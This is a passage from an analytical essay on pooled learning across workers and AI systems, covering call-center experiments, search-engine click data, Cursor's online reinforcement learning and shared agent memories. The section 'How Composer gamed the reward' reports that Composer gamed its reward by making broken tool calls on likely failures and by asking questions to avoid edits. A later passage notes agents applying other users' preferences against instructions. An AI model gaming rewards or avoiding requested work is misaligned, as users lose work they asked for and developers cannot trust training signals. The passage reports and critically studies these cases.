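Familiarity takes time to build, but people can pass on some useful knowledge in a short conversation. Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020), in *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, tested this at an American call center whose agents sold television, phone and internet services. The firm allocated calls at random within each division, so differences in revenue per call were due more to the agents than to the customers. An agent at the 75th percentile brought in about 48% more revenue per call than one at the 25th.

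For four weeks in 2017, the researchers paired 653 agents in two offices with randomly chosen partners. They assigned each sales manager's team to one of four groups:

- In the first group, partners filled in worksheets about their recent calls, asked each other for advice and wrote it down. Those who handed in their worksheets could discuss them further over a free lunch.
- In the second, pairs competed for weekly prizes worth about $50 by raising their joint sales.
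- The third group had both the meetings and the prizes.
- The fourth had partners and saw their joint results on public screens, but had neither meetings nor prizes.

Another 83 agents, in an office 600 miles away, did not know about the experiment and served as a second comparison group.

Revenue per call rose by 24% with the meetings and by 13% with the prizes. Adding prizes to the meetings made little difference. Twenty weeks after the experiment ended, agents in the two groups with meetings still sold 18% to 21% more than the comparison groups, while the effect of prizes alone had disappeared. In the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Sandvik and colleagues put the average gain from meetings more cautiously, at over 15%.

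The lasting gain suggests that agents had learned something, and the worksheets support this. Between 72% and 82% of the worksheets contained specific advice, such as how to pitch a bundle of products or handle a failed credit check. Others had only encouragement, such as "stay positive." Agents who wrote down specific knowledge made the largest lasting gains. Weak sellers with strong partners improved most, and their partners' sales held steady.

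If 18 to 21 points of a 24-point gain remained after 20 weeks, retention was roughly 94% to 97% a month. That is close to Benkard's estimate for the TriStar and far above the original figure for the Liberty shipyards. But managers believed that agents kept sharing advice after the experiment, and this advice could have replaced some of what they forgot.

Before the experiment, the agents knew who the best sellers were and believed those colleagues could help them, but they seem to have found it hard to ask. One agent described an "intimidation factor" and said the meetings had given them an excuse to talk to one of the best sellers in the company. This agrees with Szulanski's finding that willingness is not enough to transfer a practice, and it is better evidence because the researchers assigned the treatments at random. Larger prizes might have done more, although agents valued the ones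 offered at about 8% of the median agent's weekly pay. Copies of an AI model would not have this difficulty with asking, so a developer would gain nothing from removing it.

### An assistant trained on other agents' conversations

An AI assistant can offer a support agent the methods of many colleagues during a conversation, while a partner can pass on only what one person knows. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studies such an assistant at a large company that sells business software. The company's support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small American businesses. The data cover 5,172 agents and 3 million chats.

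The assistant used GPT-3, a language model far weaker than those of late 2026. Its developer trained it further on customer conversations labeled for how well and how quickly each had gone, giving more weight to those handled by top-performing agents. It suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and agents could edit or ignore its suggestions. They followed them 38% of the time on average.

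The company introduced the assistant gradually in 2020 and 2021, mostly because only two people were available to train agents in its use. The researchers could therefore compare agents who had it with others who did not have it yet:

issues resolved per hour = agent's usual level + effect of the month + effect of time in the job + β × (1 with the assistant, 0 without) + chance

The estimate of β was 0.30 issues per hour, a 15% gain over the average of 1.97 before the assistant arrived. Without adjusting for each agent's usual level, the gain would appear to be 24%, because the agents who received the assistant were already somewhat better than those who never did. The 2023 version of *Generative AI at Work* reported a similar average gain of 14%, with 34% for novices and less skilled agents.

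In the later version, the least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more issues per hour, and the most skilled fifth had no significant gain. Agents in their first month gained about 0.7 issues per hour, while those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. Luck does not seem to explain these results. Agents who have just had a bad month tend to recover, which could have produced part of the pattern, but luck would also have made output fall among the best agents. Instead, output rose steadily at every skill level after the assistant arrived.

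New agents resolved about 1.8 issues per hour at first. Without the assistant, they took eight to ten months to reach 2.5 per hour. Agents who had it from the start reached that rate in two months, and on many measures they did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. That saves a lot of time in an industry where an estimated 60% of agents leave each year.

The assistant was most useful for moderately rare problems. It shortened chats by about 10% for the most common topics, 14% for moderately rare ones and 11% for the rarest. Hutter's model of memorized problems predicts a similar pattern. A question about wage garnishment may be new to one agent even though colleagues have answered it many times, so pooled experience helps. For the rarest topics, the pool has few examples, and the assistant sometimes offered nothing.

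Agents probably also learned some of the pooled knowledge themselves. When technical failures cut off the assistant, agents who had used it still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they first received it. The gain was small if the failure came after one month and larger after three. Agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start improved even without them, while those who had often ignored them did not. These estimates are noisy because failures were rare, and customers may have asked different questions at those times. The data for these chats also covered only how long they lasted, not whether they solved the problem.

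It is less clear how much of the 15% came from pooling. Some may have come from GPT-3's fluency in English, which it had before it was trained on support chats. Agents' English became clearer and more idiomatic with the assistant, especially in the Philippines. Separating the two sources would require a second group of agents whose assistant had not been trained on colleagues' conversations. Pooling seems to have contributed, given the pattern across topics and how less skilled agents began to write more like skilled ones.

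### A randomized trial at Alibaba

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, tested a similar assistant in a larger, randomized experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The company had 5,940 support agents with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, it gave about half of them an assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents used a suggestion in about 22% of chats.

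Agents with access to the assistant identified problems 7.9% faster, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter overall. Customer ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. The effects of using the assistant were about four times as large as the effects of having access to it. But access did not change how often customers returned with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of chats. Alibaba's rules on refunds and exchanges had not changed, so diagnosing problems faster did not give agents any new solutions to offer.

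The results varied widely with agents' earlier ratings:

| Agents by earlier customer rating | Time to identify the problem | Change in customer rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest fifth | 6.4% shorter | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | 10.4% shorter | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | 10.9% shorter | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | 7.1% shorter | No significant change |
| Highest fifth | 3.9% shorter | −0.28 |

Customers of the highest-rated agents were also slightly more likely to come back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted these agents' way of working. Agents had an average of 2.7 chats open at once, and when the highest-rated ones used the assistant, they spent more time in other chats and took 9% longer to reply.

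The ratings in the table probably exaggerate the differences between groups, because agents who landed in the top or bottom fifth by luck would move back toward the average. Comparing agents only with unassisted agents in the same fifth would remove this effect. But there is still reason to doubt the size of the five estimates, because they average about 0.16 points, nearly four times the overall gain of 0.042. The general pattern is more credible, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found small declines in customer satisfaction and in the share of problems solved among the most skilled agents.

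The trial therefore only partly replicates the earlier finding. Weaker agents again benefited most, but the average gain in speed was much smaller. Alibaba's chats lasted about eight minutes and followed standard procedures, while the American company's lasted about 40 minutes and required more technical diagnosis. Alibaba's agents were also all fairly new, so even its best agents were not veterans.

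### Spreading best practice and exceeding it

Sharing what the best workers know can raise a group's average without improving on the best. If everyone closes a share s of the gap to the best worker, then

new level = old level + s × (best level − old level)

Suppose three agents resolve 1.5, 2 and 2.5 issues per hour. If sharing is complete (s = 1), all three resolve 2.5, and the average rises by 25%. The best agent has not improved, so a second round of sharing adds nothing. Any further gain has to come from a method that none of them knew.

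The results for both AI assistants look mostly like this first kind of gain. At the American company, agents who had the assistant from the start resolved more than 3 issues per hour after five months, a higher rate than unassisted agents typically reached in ten months. But that compares them with the average experienced agent. If the assistant had suggested substantially better methods than anyone in the company used, the top fifth of agents should have gained too.

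Sharing could in principle produce a worker better than any of the current ones, because the best worker overall may not be the best at every part of the job. Suppose one agent diagnoses a problem in 10 minutes and takes 20 to explain the solution, while another takes 20 and then 10. An agent who learned the faster method for each part would need 20 minutes instead of 30. At the sales firm, sellers with above-average records improved when their partners were also strong, which fits this explanation. But "strong" meant only above the median, so many of these sellers could have been learning from a partner better than themselves.

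The 15% gain is a poor estimate of what AI copies would gain by pooling, because it depends on how unequal the agents were and how much of the gap the assistant closed. Copies of the same model start with equal skill, so there is no gap to close until some of them learn something the others have not. But copies that try different approaches and keep the ones that work could discover methods that none of them started with, whereas the support assistant mainly learned from conversations that people had already had.

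The expert knowledge that an AI assistant learns from could shrink. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the best call center agents followed more of the assistant's suggestions over time, even though their conversations became slightly worse. These conversations were also training material for later versions of the assistant. The researchers saw no decline in the assistant's usefulness during the study, but they warn that future versions may be less able to solve new problems if the best agents stop working out their own answers. They suggest that companies may need to pay people for contributing to the training data as well as for helping customers.

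## Web search and Cursor: products that learn from all their users

The AI assistants at the call centers could only suggest answers, and the agents ignored most of the suggestions. Web search engines and the coding models in Cursor, a code editor, have no employee between the system and the user. The developer collects users' reactions in one place, updates a single ranking system or set of weights, and gives every user the new version. If staff turnover and reluctance to ask for help were the main limits on pooled learning, these products should improve very quickly with use.

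### How clicks improve search results

Suppose many people search for "jaguar price", skip the first two results and click the third. The search engine can then move the third result to the top for the next person who types those words. Engines have to allow for people's habit of clicking whatever is at the top, but later searchers can benefit without anyone having to write anything down or ask a colleague for advice.

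New clicks help a search engine most where it has few old ones. An engine that lost 99% of its records would still have about 100 clicks on a result that people had clicked 10,000 times, but probably none on a result they had clicked 10 times. Rare queries make up much of the traffic. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) examined a year of searches on Microsoft's engine, Bing, and found that about 39% were for queries that people entered fewer than 100 times.

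A search engine can also answer a rare query by using data from similar ones. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) grouped queries that had led people to click the same pages. In a set of 1.1 billion rare queries, it found only about a tenth as many distinct intentions. More data connected more queries in this way, so a larger engine can treat more of its rare queries as variants of common ones.

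### How much more data helps

In a study of two large search engines, He and colleagues followed about 18,000 queries that had few clicks at first and went on to collect between 1,000 and 2,000 within the year. The click-through rate, the share of searches that lead to a click, rose by about 2 percentage points over the first thousand clicks, and learning then seemed to slow. Because the researchers followed the same queries throughout, differences in difficulty could not produce this trend. A raw comparison of queries with many and few past clicks showed a much larger difference of around 20 points. Most of that difference probably came from popular queries being easier, since nearly everyone who types "facebook" wants the same site.

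Two points may still matter to a competitor. In an example from He and colleagues, a newcomer without any history reaches a rate of 60%, while established engines reach about 70%. Two or three points would then be 20% to 30% of the roughly ten-point gap.

Allcott and colleagues followed 43,991 queries that were new to Bing, in the sense that it had no record of them from the previous year. The people who enter a query can change over time. For example, those who search for a news event early may be more curious, and click more, than those who look it up later. The researchers therefore counted only the changes in click-through that they could attribute to a change in the top result. They fitted the formula

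click-through rate after n searches = α + β × (n^(1−g) − 1) / (1 − g)

Here α is the rate at the start, β is the value of more data, and g sets the shape of the curve, which is a straight line at g = 0 and logarithmic at g = 1. The estimates were β = 0.0056 and g = 0.946, so the curve is nearly logarithmic, and each doubling of searches adds about the same amount. Going from one search to two adds 0.4 percentage points, and going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds about 0.6.

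Allcott and colleagues used this curve to estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate for the top result from 23.5% to 24.8%. They also ran a field experiment on how people choose a search engine, and combined the two in a simulation. There, sharing the data left Google with 88.9% of the American desktop market, partly because most people would not notice that Bing had improved. The researchers call this part of their work more speculative than the rest because it relies on strong assumptions and only on new queries.

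We can't turn the click data into a reliable learning rate, because nobody knows the highest achievable click rate for the top result. On those market shares, Bing would have about nine times as much data, and a learning exponent of 0.3 would predict a fall in errors of almost half. If every search without a click on the top result counted as an error, errors would fall only from 76.5% of searches to 75.2%, which looks tiny beside the learning curves of factories. But many of these searches are not errors, because people may prefer the second result or find the answer without clicking. If the highest achievable click rate were 27%, the shortfall would drop from 3.5 percentage points to 2.2, which implies an exponent of about 0.21.

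### An experiment with a small search engine

Neither of these studies could change how much data a search engine had. For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025), Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues persuaded Cliqz, a small German search engine, to vary the amount it used. On one night in April 2020, Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results for the same 5,000 queries using different shares of its past click records, from 0.1% to 100%. Two research assistants and several hundred online workers rated a sample of the results on a seven-point scale, without knowing which engine had produced them.

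For popular queries, quality stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20% of its data, and its results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic, quality was much lower and was still improving when Cliqz used all of its data.

| Search engine | What varied | Measure of quality | Effect of more data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two large engines | Past clicks on a query | Click-through rate | About 2 points over the first 1,000 clicks |
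| Bing | Past searches for a new query | Clicks on the top result | 0.4 to 0.6 points per doubling |
| Cliqz | Share of click records used | Human ratings | Popular queries level off; rare ones keep improving |

Klein and colleagues conclude that small search engines need access to large engines' data to compete, though this may not be enough. Allcott and colleagues conclude that sharing the data would achieve little. The conclusions differ partly because Cliqz and Bing started with different amounts of data. Cliqz was tiny and had hardly any clicks for many of its queries, whereas Bing already had about a ninth of a very large market. Both results are consistent with pooling helping a great deal at first and much less later.

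The Bing and Cliqz results conflict more directly on the shape of the curve. If the curve were logarithmic, results for popular queries should keep improving with every doubling of data, but at Cliqz they stopped improving. Human raters may not notice small changes in the order of good results, while millions of clicks would reveal them. The new queries at Bing also rarely became very popular, so the Bing curve is weak evidence about the most common searches.

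Cliqz's method probably exaggerates the gains for rare queries. To simulate having half the data, Cliqz halved every click count and rounded down, so every result with a single click lost it. A real engine with half as many users would keep about half of those clicks. Klein and colleagues regard their estimates as conservative for other reasons. One is that Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller data sets, and retraining would probably have made its results worse.

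They also describe an experiment in which Lei, Chen and Sen cut a small Chinese search engine off from data supplied by the market leader. Clicks on its search suggestions fell by 4.6%. The small engine could adjust its algorithm to the loss, so this result may be closer to what would happen in practice.

The amount of data on each user may matter as well as the total number of searches. Using records from Yahoo, Schäfer and Sapi (2023) found in *Complementarities in learning from data* that a search engine learns more efficiently across users when it has more data on each of them. An AI assistant that knows a user's earlier projects may likewise be better able to tell why the user rejected an answer.

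Search engines also lose experience, even though their computers could store it indefinitely. Bing keeps its search records for 24 months, so if traffic is steady, the number of records stops growing after that, much as forgetting limits how much experience a factory can accumulate. The ranking system may retain some lessons from older searches.

### How Cursor trains on accepted suggestions

A search engine can store clicks separately for each query, but Cursor changes its models' weights, which also hold everything else the models have learned. The company first did this with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how the company used more than 400 million requests a day to train Tab.

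The method is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned a high score, or reward. In a simplified version of Cursor's rule, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user will accept, then

expected reward for showing a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

At p = 0.4 the expected reward is 0.15, so the model should show the suggestion. At p = 0.1 it is −0.15, and the model should show nothing. To move the weights toward this behavior, Cursor uses a standard result called the policy gradient theorem:

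direction of the update = average of [R × ∇ log π(a | s)]

In this formula, s is the state of the user's code, a is what the model did, and R is the reward. π(a | s) is the probability the model gave that action, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the weights that would raise that probability fastest. Training therefore makes actions with a positive reward more likely and those with a negative reward less likely.

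The average has to cover actions by the current model. After each update to the weights, Cursor therefore has to release the new version and collect reactions to it before taking the next step. For Tab, this took one and a half to two hours. Jackson and colleagues write that most other developers train on fixed data sets or pay people to label examples, and release new models only every few months.

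The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted almost as many suggestions as before or slightly more, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. The gain came from showing fewer bad suggestions. If users had accepted 30% before, for example, the number they rejected would have fallen by about 30%. The model usefully learned when to interrupt people with a suggestion, but this doesn't show that it learned to write code it could not write before.

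### A new version every five hours

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks by reading files, editing code and running commands. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments, but it is much harder to simulate the user than the computer. Real sessions avoid that problem. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

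1. Cursor gives users the current version of Composer, and software in the editor records how they respond.
2. The company gathers billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) from these sessions and turns the responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights and makes the changes.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including CursorBench, which uses tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
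5. If the new version does not do significantly worse on these tests, Cursor releases it and the cycle starts again.

In terms of the four steps by which a lesson moves between pizza stores, this system records and delivers lessons almost perfectly. Noticing them is still hard, because users' responses are so noisy that the company needs large batches of sessions to make progress. A discovery from a single session may have little effect.

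Cursor tested Composer 1.5 by giving different users different versions. Edits by the improved version stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%.

User feedback may become scarcer as AI systems take on longer jobs. Most users responded to an edit within an hour, but an agent that works alone for five hours gets only one judgment, while five-minute tasks would produce sixty in the same time. Jackson and colleagues expect these judgments to be clearer because the user is looking at a finished result. But one judgment on hours of work gives little information about which step went wrong. Cursor's description of a later model, Composer 2.5, notes that one error among hundreds of actions barely affects the final reward. The company therefore inserted a hint at the point of the error, such as a list of the available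 tools, and trained the model to act without the hint as it would have acted with it. This method requires a person or another AI system to find the error first.

### How Composer gamed the reward

Composer also learned to get better scores without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which the model made a broken tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Training therefore penalized Composer for failing with valid calls but not for making broken ones, and it began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

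A second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question. Questions can be useful when a request is unclear, but nothing in the reward stopped Composer from asking more and more. The share of responses with edits would have dropped sharply if the company had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

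Composer learned to avoid work much as Tab learned to show nothing when it would probably be wrong. Showing nothing in those cases made Tab better, and users were glad of it, but avoiding work was a problem in Composer because its users had asked for the work.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation because real users want their tasks done, so an attempt to game the reward "essentially becomes a bug report." This is true of faults that users notice, but not of hidden ones such as security flaws. In both of the company's examples, engineers also had to work out what had gone wrong and change the reward, so the system still depends on induced learning. Until engineers correct the reward, exact copying spreads bad behavior to every user as quickly as it would good behavior.

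Engineers have to watch for odd habits in simulated training too. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) mentions a tendency to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments and another to do everything through the command line. The company sometimes added new rewards to correct such behavior.

### What the results show about pooling

Comparing versions of Composer 1.5 over the same period avoids most of the problems with plotting performance against total use. But the figures come from Cursor, which sells the product, and are reported without margins of error. They describe the gain from only one period of training, and Cursor has apparently not published a curve relating the gain to the number of users or sessions.

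We also cannot convert the figures into a learning rate, because the company did not give the starting levels. If users had been keeping 80% of edits, a relative rise of 2.28% would bring the share to 81.8% and cut discarded edits by 9%. With a learning exponent of 0.3, that would take about 38% more experience. If they had been keeping 50%, discarded edits would fall by only 2.3%, which would take about 8% more experience.

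The tests are also much better at detecting common improvements than rare failures. If users keep 80% of edits, about 3,800 independent edits in each group would be enough to distinguish a gain of this size from chance, using a threshold of two standard errors. To detect a fault that spoils one additional edit in every 10,000, Cursor would need about 130 million edits in each group. A new version could therefore improve on average while getting worse at something rare and important, and Cursor might not notice unless another test happened to cover it.

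Cursor could measure the value of pooling directly by copying the experiment at Cliqz. It could train separate versions of one model on 1%, 10% and 100% of the sessions from the same period, then compare them on new tasks. If the 10% version did nearly as well as the 100% version, ten times as many users would probably add little. The company is also exploring versions for particular organizations or kinds of work. These could learn local habits that a general model misses, but each would learn from fewer sessions.

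Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an existing Chinese model, trained it further on a large collection of code, and then used reinforcement learning on simulated coding sessions. Because most of Composer's training did not come from live use, improvements between versions are weak evidence of how much the company learned from its users.

Changing the base model also makes some experience harder to reuse. Adjustments to the old weights do not automatically carry over to the new ones, and users' reactions to an old version are less suited to Cursor's method because they concern actions the new model might not take. The experience keeps part of its value because the developer can still use old sessions as ordinary training text.

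Cursor has since pooled its sessions in this second way on a much larger scale. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the product had become Grok Build by the end of November. Cursor and SpaceX's AI division jointly trained a model called Grok 4.5 on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor, covering many kinds of interaction between users, code and software tools. There seems to be no public test that separates the effect of these sessions from that of the rest of the training.

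## Experiments in which AI agents share memories and skills

Cursor pools its users' sessions by changing a model's weights. AI agents can also pool experience through written notes, without changing the weights, and this is much easier to test. Researchers can run the same model on the same tasks, once with only its own notes and once with every agent's notes, and compare the results.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, made this comparison with a system called ShareMem. It keeps notes on experiences, which describe how to do a task and which of the user's preferences to check, and on preferences, which record what a particular user wants. Agents share their experiences, but each agent reads only its own user's preferences. For example, a colleague's procedure for a coding task may be useful to everyone, while their way of naming variables may not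 be.

After a session, a language model compares the record with similar experiences in the user's own collection and adds, replaces or removes entries. It then decides separately whether each change belongs in the shared collection. For each new task, the agent receives at most five experiences in total from the two collections, with priority for those from the same website or kind of work.

The main test used recorded pages from real websites, with 252 tasks divided among 20 simulated users. A step succeeded if the agent chose both the right element on the page and the right action.

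| Model | No memory | Own memory | Own and shared memory | Gain from sharing (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 36.9% | 43.1% | 47.2% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 36.8% | 44.2% | 48.0% | 3.8 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 32.2% | 40.7% | 43.1% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.1% | 45.3% | 47.6% | 2.4 |

The setup favored sharing because Hu and colleagues gave each website's training examples to one user and its test tasks to another, so nobody had their own notes on the sites in their test. When they divided the examples so that users' own notes covered the right site about half of the time, Qwen's gain from sharing fell from 4.1 points to 1.3. At 99% coverage, it disappeared. Shared notes therefore helped mostly by replacing experience that a user lacked.

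The training examples also came from people. When Hu and colleagues replaced these examples with records of agents' own attempts, step success fell by 5.9 points with sharing and by 1.5 points without it. Subtracting those losses from Qwen's results in the table would eliminate the entire lead from sharing.

A second test is closer to real pooled learning, because 56 simulated users started with no experiences and built up the collection as they worked. Across 771 tasks in delivery, travel and in-store services, average success rates were between 18% and 27% without sharing, and sharing raised them by 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points. But the system recorded experiences only from tasks that the benchmark's evaluator had marked as completely successful, and deployed agents rarely get such reliable evaluations.

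In one variant, agents could also read other users' preferences, labeled by user. With all four models, this variant scored lower on average than ShareMem in both the service tasks and a coding test. Some agents applied another user's preferences despite the labels and an explicit instruction not to.

These gains are small compared with those on factory learning curves. With Qwen, sharing cut the share of failed steps from 56.9% to 52.8%, a relative drop of about 7%. If the 20 users contributed equally, the shared collection drew on about twenty times as much experience as one user's notes. On a learning curve with an exponent of 0.3, that much extra experience would cut errors by 59%, whereas a 7% cut implies an exponent of only 0.025. The comparison is harsh, since an agent could read only five notes at a time and many of its failures were probably unrelated to missing notes, but it still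 shows that text notes can fall far short of full pooling.

Collecting more notes did not help either. In the coding test, a version that only added notes built up more than 450 shared entries for each group of 20 users. The version that edited its notes kept between 1 and 40 and scored higher in all three groups. A million copies would produce an enormous number of notes, so merging and deleting them could be most of the work.

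### Skills rewritten overnight

*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that shares skills, which are written procedures an agent loads when a task needs them. During the day, software records what each user's agent does, including every error message. At night, another AI agent groups the sessions by the skill they used, compares successes with failures, and then rewrites the skill, creates a new one or makes no change. Several users' sessions can show where a procedure works and where it fails, which is hard to learn from one user. The system then runs the old and new versions on relevant tasks, a model judges which did better, and all users get that version the next morning.

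The test ran for six days with eight simulated users, whose tasks came from a benchmark of 60. The same model, Qwen3-Max, did the tasks and revised the skills.

| Kind of task | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social interaction | 54.0% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| Search and retrieval | 22.7% | 30.0% | 34.6% |
| Creative work | 11.6% | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| Safety | 24.0% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

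Some of the improvement is probably luck, because a system that retests itself and keeps only the higher scores will appear to improve even if nothing changes. The search score rose to 34.6% on day 4 and the safety score to 32% on day 5, but the nightly records list no new skill before either increase. The system had retested its existing skills, scored higher and kept the result as its new best.

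The other gains, of 6 to 10 points, all came after the first night, when the system had accepted a single skill in each case. One skill gave a strict order of steps for summarizing a company's messages, and the other two made agents check that their input files existed. The system rejected most later candidates. We would expect this if a few common problems caused many of the failures, but a benchmark with only 60 tasks would also run out of new problems quickly. The scores compare the system with its own first day, so they don't show how much eight users would have gained by improving their skills separately.

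Ma and colleagues also tried one round of revision on three simple requests. The success rate for saving a report rose from 28% to 100%, because the agent had mainly lacked instructions on where and how to save it. The success rate for working out deadlines, which took more reasoning, rose only from 41% to 48%.

Passing a nightly test does not prove that a skill is useful. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents*, measured each skill's contribution by taking it away:

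contribution = score with all skills − score without this skill

In the system they examined, the agent had accepted a new skill because its average reward rose by 0.006, with a standard error of about 0.004. Removing that skill made almost no difference, while removing one of the original skills lowered the score by 0.084. On a different set of questions, that original skill's estimated contribution was −0.035, although the estimate was too imprecise to establish harm. As at Cursor, software handled the recording and delivery, but it was still difficult to tell which skills worked and where they fitted.

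### How one agent learns during a long task

Knowing how quickly an agent learns alone helps in judging how much pooling adds. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, measured this over roughly 38,000 hours of work on 134 tasks. The tasks ranged from scientific analysis and software engineering to mathematical proofs and games, and took human experts an average of 57 hours. Agents worked on each task for at least 12 hours and could test their work and submit it for an official score as they went.

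Progress on a single task was often uneven, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. But the average over all tasks closely followed the formula

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^β)

S(t) is the best score so far after t hours. Smax is the ceiling that the score approaches, tmid is the time at which it reaches half of that ceiling, and β sets how sharply progress is concentrated around that time. Rearranging the formula gives the distance still to go:

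Smax − S(t) = Smax / (1 + (t/tmid)^β)

Once t is many times tmid, the right-hand side is close to Smax × (t/tmid)^(−β), so the distance to the ceiling shrinks as a power law. In a pure power law, errors keep falling toward zero, but here the ceiling can be well below a perfect score, and further work on the task does not remove the remaining errors.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, averaged 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve. A rough fit to its published averages gives a ceiling of about 54, a tmid of about 50 minutes and a β of about 1.1. On that fit, running for 120 hours would add less than 3 points to the twelve-hour score. If errors followed a pure power law through the scores at two and twelve hours, the score at 120 hours would be about 64. The scores in between fit the curve with a ceiling better, because they rose faster early and slower later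 than the power law predicts.

The ceiling, Smax, is specific to a particular model and way of working. Of the five models tested, Opus 4.8 had the highest 12-hour average and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the lowest, at 31.0. The same formula also fitted runs of up to 72 hours on smaller sets of tasks, but *EdgeBench* warns against treating Smax as an absolute limit on performance.

Two features of the scores limit the comparison with a factory. They record the best result so far, so they cannot fall when an agent forgets something or makes its work worse. They also cover learning only within one task. An agent that spent 12 hours reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal began its next task without that experience.

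Newer models learned faster within a task. To limit the influence of prior knowledge, the researchers chose 18 tasks on which models' first attempts were about equally good, then measured how much the models improved over two hours. That gain grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the trend across leading models shows it doubling roughly every three months. In any plot covering several releases, new models could easily obscure the effect of pooling, just as new cranes obscured learning at Calship.

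### One long run or many short ones

*EdgeBench* includes a small test of whether many short runs are as good as one long one, which would let a million copies do a century's learning in an hour. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 points in one continuous 12-hour run. The best of six separate two-hour runs, each starting from nothing, reached 36.1.

The continuous run's score rose partly because it built on its earlier attempts, not just because many tries gave it more chances to get lucky. The six short runs could have finished in two hours if they had run at the same time, but they would still have scored 6.9 points less. Because they shared nothing, the test provides a baseline for parallel work without pooling. It doesn't show how much of the gap the six agents could have closed by exchanging notes.

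In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained one model to act as a small company, in which a "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists. The agents all use the same weights, exchange notes on a message board while they work, and are rewarded for their joint result. The full team beat a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 points higher.

Most of that gain came from doing more computation. A single agent that could write as much text as the whole team achieved about four-fifths of the gain. Eight independent attempts, with a selector picking the best, reached similar average scores. The team's main advantage was speed. The researchers estimated that it needed about a third as much time as the single agent with the same text allowance. On EdgeBench, teams with two or four specialists overtook the single agent after about 0.4 hours and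 stayed ahead for the rest of the 12 hours.

Parallel work can therefore replace a good deal of sequential work, at least for agents trained to cooperate. Two other models that lacked this training did worse as teams than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. The gains were largest for knowledge work that is easy to divide, and working in teams did not help with coding.

But agents working as a team on one task have to divide the job and make their pieces fit, while copies serving separate customers finish their own jobs and only have to share what they learn. Zarov and colleagues mention that OpenAI had around 10,000 agents running at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem. That is good evidence that very large teams can be useful, but it is little evidence of what a copy in a law office could learn from copies in hospitals.

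Coordination problems also arise mainly in teams. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game together. With two older models, the share of proposed code changes that made it into the game fell steeply as the group grew. Most newer models avoided this by keeping to their own files and hardly working together. Copies that share only lessons don't have to edit the same files, though their lessons may still contradict one another.

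### How much copies repeat one another

Overlap made the largest difference in the earlier calculations for a million copies. Bertalanič and Fortuna measured overlap by giving up to 30 copies of a model the same question and letting them debate it. Based on the variety of their final answers, 30 copies were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones on multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on mathematical word problems.

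Debate caused part of the overlap. On the word problems, copies that reconsidered their own answers without seeing any others were worth about six independent ones. Copies that saw answers to unrelated questions did about as well, so the benefit of debating apparently came from reconsidering. Mixing three model families raised the ceiling on the word problems from about 1.8 to 2.9.

Those figures are too pessimistic for pooled learning. All 30 copies answered the same question, and on an easy question they should agree because they all get it right. Most of the models were also small. Copies working for different customers would face different problems, which would give them more chances to learn something new.

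Jung and Na (2026), in *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, come closer to that situation. They had 32 AI judges hold separate conversations with a chatbot and note its faults. After merging notes that described the same issue, they found

distinct issues = 7.8 × N^0.69

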